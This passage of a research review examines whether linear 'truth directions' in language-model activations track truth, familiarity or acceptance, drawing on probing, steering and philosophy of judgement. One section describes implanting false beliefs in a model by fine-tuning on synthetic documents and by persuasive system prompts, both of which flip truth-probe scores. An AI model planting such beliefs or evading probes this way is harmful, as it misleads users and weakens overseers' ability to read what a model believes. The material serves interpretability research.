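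Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in pictures of LLaMA-2 13B. City sentences and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction. The model with t_G and t_P predicts this sequence. True and false affirmative sentences differ along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P, and if t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine between those two directions is

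(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

It is −1 when only t_P is present, 0 when the two have equal length and +1 when only t_G is present. Using the variance shares as rough stand-ins for the squared lengths gives about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

The model may judge the clause first and then apply the negation, but the measurements are also compatible with two separate processes, where a signal of association fades in one and a judgement of the sentence forms in the other. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the early signal and checking whether the later one changes with it.

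Model capability also seems to matter. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics with Llama 2 7B, on four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five with the base Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, all four types of probe performed about equally well. They therefore attribute the earlier failures to the models rather than the probes.

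They used a lenient standard, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They read the smaller models at layer 12 or 13 and the largest at layer 33. In Llama 3.1 8B, t_P and t_G balance at about layer 12, so the smaller models' mixed results may be due as much to the choice of layer as to model size. But depth cannot be the whole explanation, because most of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance on negated sentences even at layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30b, where t_G should have dominated if that model followed the same pattern. LLaMA 30b is an older model, so this result is consistent with the explanation based on capability.

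### Sentences with "and" and "or"

In a compound sentence, a direction could evaluate a single component or the whole sentence. Bürger and colleagues built conjunctions on the template "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]." Each component was true with a probability of 1/√2, or about 71%, which makes half of the conjunctions true. A direction that evaluated only the second component would classify 79% of them correctly, so accuracy near that level would be little evidence that a direction evaluates the whole conjunction.

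Truth directions generalize well to compound sentences, at least in simple cases. Directions fitted to affirmative and negated sentences separated true conjunctions and disjunctions from false ones, and adding compound sentences to the training data helped only marginally. Bao and colleagues likewise found that probes fitted to simple sentences transferred to both kinds in Llama 3.1 8B, though on three of the six topics the probes did noticeably better with "and" than with "or". Marks and Tegmark report that true and false conjunctions separate in later layers than true and false simple sentences do.

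A direction could perfectly separate true from false conjunctions, and true from false disjunctions, without distinguishing "and" from "or". Suppose it merely counted true components. Every true conjunction would score 2 and every false one 0 or 1, while every false disjunction would score 0 and every true one 1 or 2, so both AUROCs would be 1. A better test uses one threshold for both kinds of sentence. With one true component, the "and" sentence is false and the "or" sentence is true, but a direction that only counted would give them the same score. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from t_G uses a threshold learned from simple sentences, and it was more accurate on compounds than logistic regression or the label-free method. That is some evidence that t_G responds to the whole sentence. However, a threshold can be misplaced even when the direction works well. In one test,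 the classifier got about 200 false city sentences wrong even though t_G separated true from false perfectly.

Counting tasks rule out the shortcut more clearly. Checking the sentence "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" requires counting the German cities and comparing the total with the number stated. If the list has only two cities and the stated number is 2, it is enough to check that both are in the country. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe fitted to the two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe fitted to the five-city sentences scored 0.82. Some information about the truth of the five-city sentences was therefore present, but not along the direction that worked for the two-city ones. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities.

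Negation is the clearest evidence that t_G evaluates more than the parts of a sentence. Most of t_G's successes with compound sentences come where counting the true parts would also do well, and t_G fails to transfer where counting is not enough.

### Where the evaluation sits in the text

Researchers usually read the final token, but the best position varies. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2 7B and 13B gather information about a whole sentence at its closing punctuation. The 70B model did so for sentences about cities but not for those about Spanish translations. Levinstein and Herrmann read the last word instead of the full stop, after finding in initial tests that the choice made little difference.

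A prompt that asks for a verdict makes it harder to tell what the direction evaluates. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares a plain statement with one placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". Replacing the colon with a full stop hardly changed the direction. Removing the word "Answer" brought it close to the direction for the plain statement, even though the question remained. After a cue to answer, the activation may reflect the reply the model is about to give as well as an evaluation of the sentence it has just read.

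When a prompt contains several claims, the score seems to apply to the last one. Bao and colleagues placed five worked examples before a multiple-choice question and its proposed answer. Probes performed almost identically whether all five examples were correct or three were wrong.

### Is the general direction itself a mixture?

Before anyone tested negated sentences, t_G + t_P looked like a single truth direction. When every training sentence is affirmative, p is always +1 and the model reduces to μ + τ(t_G + t_P), so such data cannot separate the two vectors. t_G could also be a sum of directions that the data cannot separate. Suppose s is +1 for sentences in English and −1 for sentences in another language, and activations contain a further term τs t_S. A researcher who uses only English sentences would find t_G + t_S and mistake it for the general direction. That direction could then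 fail, or even reverse, in the other language.

Bürger and colleagues can answer this particular example. They fitted their classifier to English sentences and tested it on German translations, and its accuracy fell by only a few percentage points. They also looked for further directions by averaging activations separately for true and false sentences within each topic. Two dimensions accounted for more than 60% of the variation in these averages, and no third dimension stood out when they added compound or German sentences.

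But these tests cover only the variations that someone thought to include, and Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. After they removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a direction could still separate true from false city sentences, but it failed on other topics. When they added conjunctions to the training data, they found a direction that also worked on compound sentences about other topics, so some truth-related structure lies outside the plane spanned by t_G and t_P.

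The directions for affirmative sentences (t_G + t_P) and negated ones (t_G − t_P) span the same plane as t_G and t_P and fit the same data equally well, so either pair could serve as axes. Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because true and false number comparisons separate along t_G alone. Another reason is that t_P fades in later layers, where t_G can separate true from false without it in both affirmative and negated sentences.

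*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fits one direction for being true and another for being false in 16 models. If truth were a single axis, these would point in opposite directions, with a cosine of about −1. They were less opposed than that, and the probe that generalised better gave the less opposed pair. The paper concludes that true and false are related concepts but not polar opposites. However, the probes sort statements into more than two classes, so both directions may also contain whatever distinguishes true and false statements from the remaining class. That alone would keep them from being exact opposites.

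## Does the direction track truth or only familiarity?

The polarity-sensitive direction t_P may respond only to how strongly two names are associated. Association is a poor explanation for the general direction t_G, which also classifies negated sentences correctly. But some other kinds of familiarity could still explain what a truth direction responds to.

### Four kinds of familiarity

A language model computes one kind, likelihood, directly, since its basic task is to assign probabilities to the next token. Researchers usually summarise the likelihood of a text u₁ … u_N as its perplexity:

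perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁))

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

Resemblance to the training text is harder to measure because developers rarely publish their training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* uses OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and reports that a statement's perplexity correlates closely with how often its word sequences occur in that data. The two measures can still differ for a single sentence, since a sentence that nobody has written before may have low perplexity.

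The people and places in a sentence can also be familiar to a model that has never seen anything like the sentence. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Barack Obama, about whom a model has stored a lot, with Brenda Johnston, about whom it may have stored nothing. Lastly, a claim can be familiar because many people believe it, whether or not it is true.

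These kinds of familiarity don't always coincide with truth or with each other. The entries in this table are rough judgements, and "likely" means more likely than the same sentence about another country.

| Statement | True | Likely text | Names recognised | Commonly believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | yes | yes |
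| Pairs is in Farnce | yes | no | perhaps not | yes |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates (invented names) | neither | no | no | no |

### Surprising truths and familiar falsehoods

People also have trouble distinguishing truth from familiarity. They tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. The leading explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

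Language models sometimes show a similar effect in the ratings they write. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that the effect varies by model, and that repetition did not significantly raise GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. But ratings in a model's output don't show what a direction in its activations responds to.

Surprising truths and familiar falsehoods can test whether the direction tracks familiarity. If it does, surprising truths should score low and familiar falsehoods high, while the other readings predict the reverse. Negating sentences is an easy way to produce both, although "Paris is not in Japan" is surprising only in its wording. The test works only if the model knows that the falsehoods are false. If it has absorbed a familiar myth as true, the attitude reading also predicts a high score, so the test can't distinguish that reading from the familiarity one.

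Familiarity could affect the score in two ways. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let f measure how familiar the statement is, from −1 (very unfamiliar) to +1 (very familiar), and let r measure how well the model recognises the content, from 0 to 1.

- Familiarity fixes the sign: score ≈ f
- Familiarity decides whether the content gets a score at all: score ≈ r τ

If familiarity determines whether a statement's score is positive or negative, a direction should rank statements backwards wherever the familiar ones are mostly false, and its AUROC should fall below 0.5. If familiarity affects only the size of the score, the scores of true and false statements should both shrink towards zero as the statements become less familiar to the model. Noise would then obscure the difference between them, so the AUROC should fall towards 0.5 but not below it.

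### Likely text that is false

Marks and Tegmark measured how closely truth correlates with likelihood in their own data, using the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 gives each statement.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 |
| The same, with "not" | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and their meanings | 0.95 |
| The same, with "not" | −0.89 |

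The negative figures arise because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A likelihood detector would be almost indistinguishable from a truth detector on affirmative translations, but it would be wrong most of the time on negated ones.

They then trained probes to detect likelihood, using 10,000 pieces of text that make no factual claim and end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes were accurate on affirmative translations but did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability conflict. So the activations contain a direction for likelihood, and its correlation with truth can reverse when the two conflict, as the first hypothesis predicts.

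Marks and Tegmark fitted truth probes to city sentences with and without "not", and the probes classified between 96% and 99% of negated translations correctly. Truth and probability have a correlation of −0.89 on those translations, so a direction that tracked only likelihood could not have done this. This is the best evidence that likelihood does not determine the sign of a well-fitted truth direction. Directions fitted only to affirmative sentences also contain t_P, so this evidence doesn't cover them.

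The steering results are less tidy. Marks and Tegmark asked the model for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE on a translation and shifted its activations along a direction while it processed the statement. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), with D⁺ for true statements, D⁻ for false ones and D* for false ones after the shift. The size of the effect is

(D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

which is 0 if the shift does nothing and 1 if the model now calls false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. With D⁺ = 0.8, D⁻ = −0.8 and D* = 0.32, for example, the effect is 1.12/1.6, or 0.70. They calculated the effect of turning true statements false in the same way. The table gives the results for directions found by the difference of means.

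| Direction fitted to | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The likelihood direction is weaker, but its effect of 0.70 is large for a direction fitted to text with no truth values in it. Logistic regression on the same text gave a direction with almost no effect in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the correlation of 0.95 on these translations may be responsible, and they list the result among their open questions. The model may use likelihood as a cue to truth, much as people use ease of processing. The experiment did not test cases where this cue is misleading, because all the test statements were affirmative, but repeating it on negated translations would do so.

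### What the wording gives away

A probe can also exploit regularities in the wording of the statements it learns from. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, estimates how far this could go by training classifiers on nothing but the short sequences of letters and words in each statement, with no access to a language model. Their accuracy is a floor, and a probe's score counts for something only to the extent that it exceeds the floor:

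share recovered = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets the floor is near chance, but on the number comparisons it is between 0.97 and 0.99. The wording of those comparisons nearly determines whether they are true. For example, a "larger than" sentence that opens with "ninety" is usually true. If a probe does well after training on such comparisons, that is therefore very little evidence that it tracks truth.

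Wording classifiers did much worse than the published probes when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Garg trained the classifiers on the number comparisons and tested them on Spanish translations, where they scored 0.49 and the probes 0.97. The probes therefore close 94% (0.48/0.51) of the gap between the classifiers' score and a perfect score. Garg also trained the classifiers on city sentences with and without "not" and tested them on negated translations, where they scored 0.50 and the probes 0.96 to 0.99.

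The wording baselines rule out the possibility that probes only memorise phrasing from their training sentences, but they are weaker evidence against familiarity. The language model has information about how often people write "Paris" near "France" on the web, which a classifier trained on a few thousand labelled sentences lacks. The baselines therefore have to be read together with the likelihood control, which tests for this kind of familiarity.

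### Repeating a falsehood in training

Negation changes the likelihood of a statement within a single sentence. A more drastic test is to make a falsehood familiar by training a model on it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wrote detailed descriptions of worlds in which some false claim holds, generated 40,000 documents per claim in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false claims in four classes:

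- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
- false but conceivable events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

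They fitted a logistic regression probe to 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to questions about the implanted claims. They counted a claim as implanted on a question when the probe classified the false answer as true and the original, correct answer as false. After the model was trained on the documents, claims met this criterion at a high rate in every class except the egregious one.

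The inversions don't show whether the direction tracks familiarity or what a model accepts, because training on the documents increased both for these claims, and either could explain an inversion. The evidence for acceptance is that a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature in code for a smart oven, and models mostly kept their implanted beliefs through four rounds of argument with another model.

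The egregious claims are more informative because they had as many documents as the others, yet the probe still mostly scored them as false. If the number of repetitions determined the sign of the probe's score, the inverse cube law should have scored as high as the golf story. This resembles the pattern in people, for whom repetition does little to make extremely implausible statements seem true.

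Familiarity could still reasonably explain this difference. The web contains an enormous amount of text about the inverse square law and very little about Dustin Johnson's contract, so 40,000 documents might make the golf story more familiar than the true version but leave the inverse cube law far less familiar than the inverse square law. On this account, plausibility is just familiarity from earlier training. Comparing the likelihoods the model assigns to the true and false versions after training would help settle the question. If the model assigned a higher likelihood to the inverse cube law and the probe still scored it as false, that would be evidence against the familiarity account.

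Slocum and colleagues also found that a persuasive system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) inverted the probe's scores for most claims without any training. The inversion therefore doesn't require exposure during training, although a prompt can make the claim likely in context. Models that had only been prompted often dropped the claim when challenged, so an inverted score is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds it.

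Slocum and colleagues also used a second kind of probe to look for any remaining difference. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

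When Slocum and colleagues examined one such probe with a sparse auto-encoder, they found some features that respond to truth and others that respond to "normalness", or how statistically ordinary or culturally conventional a text is. The probe may have relied on the synthetic documents containing more words that express surprise than ordinary web text. Here familiarity helped the probe get the right answer. This finding also means, as Slocum and colleagues point out, that a model can represent an implanted claim differently from ordinary knowledge without disbelieving it.

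### Text the model can barely read

The evidence that a truth direction depends on familiarity comes from changing the form of statements while preserving their meaning. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* altered true and false statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging them into the word order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, and machine-translating them into French and Spanish. It then fitted new probes to each altered version, so a drop in performance can't be explained by testing a probe on a kind of text it wasn't fitted to.

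In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on simple unaltered statements was at least 0.96. It fell as average perplexity rose, whether the scores came from a linear probe, a small neural network or the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false" when asked. AUROC fell in all four model families, but at very different rates. It hardly fell in Gemma-3 4B and fell most steeply in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

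Ignorance of the facts does not explain the decline. When the researchers kept only exam questions that the model answered correctly in their usual form, the probes' AUROC started higher but fell at about the same rate.

However, refitting the probes sets the direction's orientation anew each time, so the study could not have detected a reversal of sign. For example, probes fitted to affirmative sentences often rank negated ones backwards, but the refitted neural-network probe did as well on negated statements as on the originals. The brittleness results are therefore evidence only about whether content gets a usable score, not about whether familiarity determines the sign.

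Even if these results are evidence for a gate, they don't show that the gate depends on likelihood. Translation hardly changed perplexity, yet it damaged the separation between true and false statements more than the perplexity of the translated text would predict. Topics with low perplexity weren't reliably more robust either. The separation held up well for questions on electrical engineering, which started out less likely, but deteriorated sharply for questions on US history, which started out more likely. A typo that turns "Paris" into "Pairs" makes the text less likely and also makes the city harder to recognise, so the typo results could be due to garbled names rather than likelihood.

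The translation result is also hard to reconcile with that of Bürger and colleagues, whose classifier lost only a few percentage points of accuracy between English and German in a closely related model. The two studies used different languages and statements, and errors in the machine translations may have contributed to the discrepancy.

### Names the model does not know

Cheang and colleagues studied recognition directly, in answers that a model produces itself. They had Llama 3 8B complete prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject's name. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the final token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers. "Chicago" would be an associated error, since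 Obama's name and Chicago often occur together. If the model has nothing stored about Brenda Johnston and answers "Portland", the error is unassociated.

Detectors that use the model's internal signals separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUROCs on associated errors were only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and only incidentally whether the answer is right.

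Their sorting by popularity, measured by views of the subject's Wikipedia page, supports this.

| Subjects | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

For obscure subjects, a recognition detector would look like a truth detector, because almost all errors come from the model having nothing to recall. For famous subjects, nearly a third of the errors are associated errors.

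This is strong evidence that recognition contributes to what such detectors measure, but it doesn't show that a truth direction tracks recognition instead of acceptance. An associated error is an answer that the model gave, and the model may well accept it. If the model accepts "Obama was born in Chicago", the attitude reading predicts a high score for the same reason as for a correct answer. A statement that the model rejects despite a strong association between its terms, such as "Paris is not in France", would distinguish the readings, and on such statements the better truth directions track truth.

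Statements that are neither true nor false offer another comparison, because they can be familiar or unfamiliar without any fact for the model to get right. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used two kinds. Some put invented names in ordinary templates, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and others come from well-known fiction, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". In each of sixteen models, they fitted a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group as true, refitted the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its judgements changed. As a control, they did the same with random vectors.

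| Domain | Invented names relabelled | Fiction relabelled | Random vectors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Medical uses of drugs | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Bikini Bottom appears often in the stories models are trained on, and activations for statements about it form a compact group that a probe can classify as true or not true without changing how it classifies other statements. Statements about Norminsk lie close to the boundary between true and false, so a probe trained to classify them as true will misclassify some statements that really are true. With word definitions, about a third of all judgements changed from true to not true.

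The two groups also differ in size, with 1,752 invented statements about cities and only 700 fictional ones, and relabelling a larger group shifts the boundary more. But size can't explain the whole difference, because the medical groups were much closer in size, at 1,000 and 804, and the gap in changed judgements was still nearly tenfold.

These percentages describe how a probe changes when a researcher changes its labels. The model's activations stay the same throughout, so no model came to treat 40% of definitions differently.

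The positions of the groups help more in choosing between the two hypotheses. Dies and colleagues measured the distance between activations, averaged over all their entries. For cities, false statements were 0.40 from true ones, invented statements 0.58 and fiction 2.28. If familiarity pushed a statement towards the true side, famous fiction should have been nearer to the true statements than the invented statements were, but it was much farther away. If familiarity is instead a gate, unrecognised statements should score near zero, which fits their position beside the boundary.

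However, the averages cover thousands of entries, and a truth direction uses one particular combination of those entries. Fiction also differs in style, even in its letter patterns, though Dies and colleagues note that the stylistic difference is smallest for cities, where the gap in activations is largest.

### Common beliefs

Common belief is the hardest kind of familiarity to rule out. Levinstein and Herrmann raised the possibility that early probes might track whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true, and Marks and Tegmark accept that they cannot rule this out with their own simple, uncontroversial statements. "Paris is in France" is both true and commonly believed. Adding negated statements doesn't separate the two properties, because "Paris is not in Japan" is also both true and commonly believed.

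Popular misconceptions can help test this because they are familiar but false. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, mostly about such misconceptions, and *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the false answers occur often in training data. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, probes fitted to TruthfulQA's questions and answers reached an AUROC of at least 0.75, so the activations do carry information that separates true answers from popular errors. But because the probes were fitted to TruthfulQA itself, they may have learned to recognize features typical of misconceptions and score them as false. In that case they would still be tracking familiarity, with familiar claims scored as false instead of true. A fairer test would fit the direction to plain statements and apply it to misconceptions that the model rejects when asked.

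Outdated beliefs offer another way to test this. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the direction separating what people in a past era believed from what they thought was false is almost at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that the model represents "people believed this" separately from "this is true". But it is only limited evidence, because truth probes at nearly right angles to each other can still transfer well to each other's data. The paper also warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. Scoring the era's beliefs with the truth direction, and true and false statements with the era direction, would show whether the two directions measure different things in practice.

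## Does the direction show acceptance, or only that a statement is classed as true?

Even if a truth direction passed every test for familiarity, a high score could mean either that the model accepts the statement or only that it classes the statement as true. The logician Gottlob Frege argued in the nineteenth century that accepting a statement is different from representing it as true.

### Thinking a thought without judging it

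In *Sense and Reference* (1948, first published in German in 1892), Frege uses "thought" to mean what a declarative sentence expresses, roughly a proposition. One can grasp a thought without taking it to be true. For example, someone listening to an epic poem can understand the statement that Odysseus was set ashore at Ithaca while asleep without caring whether Odysseus existed. For Frege, a judgement is "not the mere comprehension of a thought, but the recognition of its truth".

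Frege argued that adding the predicate "is true" to a thought does not amount to judging it. "The thought that 5 is a prime number is true" expresses the same thought as "5 is a prime number", and an actor can speak either sentence on stage without asserting anything. According to his notes from 1897 and 1906, excerpted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, when someone uses "It is true that 2 is prime" to express a judgement, the sentence's assertive force expresses the judgement and the word "true" contributes nothing to it.

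The same argument applies to a direction in activation space:

1. Suppose that a component of an activation represents "this statement is true".
2. That is one more content, and a system can take different attitudes to it. It can suppose that the statement is true, or represent somebody else as thinking so.
3. The component could therefore be present although the system does not accept the statement.
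4. A further component for "it is true that this statement is true" would not help, because a system can suppose that as well.

Acceptance must then be something other than extra content. Fodor says it is the role a representation plays in the rest of the system.

This shows that a truth direction could exist without acceptance, but it doesn't show that actual truth directions are like that. Frege's logical notation has a judgement stroke, a sign placed in front of a formula to mark that the writer asserts it, without adding to the formula's content. A direction might work like the stroke or like the word "true". Its geometry would be the same in both cases, so we need evidence about when the score rises and how the model then uses it.

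### Where truth and acceptance come apart

One could reply that the distinction makes no practical difference, because anyone who understands "Paris is in France" and accepts that it is true will also accept that Paris is in France. Frege holds that "It is true that Paris is in France" says the same thing as "Paris is in France". If he is right, accepting one is the same as accepting the other.

But the equivalence connects *accepting* that a statement is true with accepting the statement. It doesn't connect *representing* it as true with accepting it. These can separate wherever a text puts a claim forward without vouching for it:

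- a supposition: "Suppose that Greg is a nurse."
- a question: "Is Greg a nurse?"
- the antecedent of a conditional: "If Greg is a nurse, he works nights."
- a quotation: "The form reads 'Greg is a nurse.'"
- a belief report: "Laura believes that Greg is a nurse."

A test needs claims that the model cannot check against what it has learned, such as "Greg is a nurse", where the text is the only source. A model could accept that Paris is in France while it processes "Suppose that Paris is in France", so a high score would fit both readings. The attitude reading predicts that the score for "Greg is a nurse" will rise when the text states the claim and stay near the middle when the text only introduces it as a supposition. The truth-property reading allows the score to rise in both cases, because the claim is true in the supposed situation. Neither reading predicts a rise when the claim appears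 in a question.

Models have some information about whether a speaker is vouching for a claim. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies believing it. The absurdity goes away if the speaker is only reading the first half from a worksheet. The researchers asked the models whether what a speaker called Robin said made sense, both when Robin asserted the sentence and when Robin read the first half aloud.

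| Sentence | Rise in "yes" answers, no reasoning | Rise with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence whose first half Robin reads aloud | 40 points | 53 points |
| Ordinary coherent sentence | 15 points | 6 points |
| Moorean sentence that is not on the worksheet | 10 points | −4 points |

The models distinguished the two acts, but perhaps not by reasoning about Robin. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that models apply a remembered rule about the paradox. Their study covered only the models' answers, so it did not test whether the truth score of "it is raining" differs between the two scenes, which would be easy to check.

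### Accepting first and rejecting later

Frege treats grasping a thought as one step and judging it to be true as a second step that may not follow. In *How Mental Systems Believe*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert (1991) argued that human minds don't work this way. He attributed the two-step view to Descartes and took from Spinoza the alternative that people accept a claim as they understand it, and reject it afterwards if they have the time and energy.

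Gilbert describes a library where people need to be able to tell fiction from non-fiction at a glance. Librarians could put tags of one colour on fiction and another colour on non-fiction. Or they could tag only the fiction, which saves effort if most books are non-fiction. Under the second scheme, a new novel that hasn't been tagged yet looks like non-fiction. Similarly, on the Spinozan theory, a false claim that somebody has understood but not yet assessed looks like a true one.

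Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990. They told participants that they would learn Hopi words from sentences such as "A monishna is a star", and shortly after each sentence the screen showed whether it was true or false. On some trials, a tone interrupted them at that moment and they had to press a button. Participants later remembered more of the false sentences as true if they had been interrupted, but interruption didn't make them remember true sentences as false. One would expect this asymmetry if interruption prevented people from attaching a "false" tag.

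Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not: On the Possibility of Suspending Belief*, objected to the original materials. Learning that a monishna is not a star tells people almost nothing about what it is, so there is little to remember. When they used statements whose denial is informative, interrupting people no longer made them worse at remembering that the statements were false. They conclude that people may be able to understand a claim while suspending belief in it. The original asymmetry may therefore reflect how people remember uninformative denials more than how belief works.

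The two schemes differ over where claims that the model has not assessed should lie along a truth direction. With two tags, they should lie between the true and false claims, but with only a "false" tag, they should lie among the true ones. Dies and colleagues found statements about invented places near the boundary, which fits the two-tag scheme better, although the boundary's position partly reflects their decision to label invented statements as not true.

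### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

Training a language model to predict the next token doesn't directly reward it for marking statements as true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes a reason why a truth direction might form anyway. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, then recognizing that one statement is false helps the model predict the next.

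Their toy world makes this exact. Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. "Capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British" would be one. With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise a random draw from a list of |A| attributes replaces each of them. A model that has memorised the correct attributes but ignores the first pair can do no better than to give the correct y′ the probability

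ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

every time. A model that checks the first pair can be confident after a true one and spread its probability over the whole list after a false one. When the list is long, checking reduces the average loss by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. That is 1 bit if half of the examples are true, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The simplest version of the model has a single layer, and one can follow how it does the checking. Let g(x) be the correct attribute for subject x, and g⁻¹(y) the subject that attribute y belongs to. Training leads the model to respond to a subject by subtracting that subject's vector and adding the vector of its correct attribute. It responds to an attribute by adding the vector of the matching subject and subtracting the attribute's own. With all four weights set to 1, the total is

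(g⁻¹(y) − x) + (g(x) − y)

For a true pair such as "France, Paris", both brackets are zero, so the total is zero. For a false pair such as "France, Rome", the total is (Italy − France) + (Paris − Rome), which has length 2 if the four vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

The residue points in a different direction for each false pair, so a linear probe can't use it yet. The next step in the model, normalisation, rescales every activation to the same length. In a simple example, the rest of the activation has length 2, is the same for every pair and lies at right angles to the residue. A true pair has no residue, so after rescaling to length 1, this shared part has length 1. If a false pair has a residue of length 2, its whole activation has length √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.83, and rescaling shrinks the shared part to 2/2.83 ≈ 0.71. True pairs therefore have a larger value than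 false pairs along a fixed direction. Rescaling also makes any evidence the activation holds about the next attribute larger after a true pair than after a false one, which makes the prediction sharper. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false at the attribute token in this model.

They then trained a less restricted one-layer model with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true examples. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at about the time the model began to lower the probability of the correct second attribute after a false first pair. A higher share of true examples delayed the signal, which still formed at 99.9% but not at 100%. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences, with one kind of fact at a time, went through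 the same two phases.

The theory depends on falsehoods clustering in real text, and the evidence for that is thin. Ravfogel and colleagues report that annotators labelled 2.1% of events in news articles as certainly false, and that two such events appear in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record how an article presents an event. If an article correctly reports that a meeting did not take place, the meeting is labelled false even though the statement is true. The clustering may therefore only show that some articles contain more denials than others.

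Ravfogel and colleagues found better support in a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B. They gave it sentences about which language someone speaks, and the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. The model does assign falsehoods a higher probability after other falsehoods, but this doesn't show that its truth direction formed for that reason. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possibility among several.

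If truth directions arise in this way, the truth-property reading gains some support. The toy model stores what it has learned about France as a link between France and Paris, and processing "France, Rome" leaves that link intact. The truth signal marks whether the text is correct, which helps the model predict whether the text's next claim will be correct. After a false pair, the model relies less on its stored facts to predict the next word because it has classed the text as unreliable, but it still takes those facts to be true.

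When a text conflicts with facts the model has stored, a defender of the attitude reading could fairly say that the mismatch is itself the model's disagreement with the text. But acceptance also covers new claims, such as that Greg is a nurse, and the toy model contains no stored fact to compare them with. The toy model is not evidence against the familiarity reading either, since the true attribute in it is defined as the one that appears most often with its subject.

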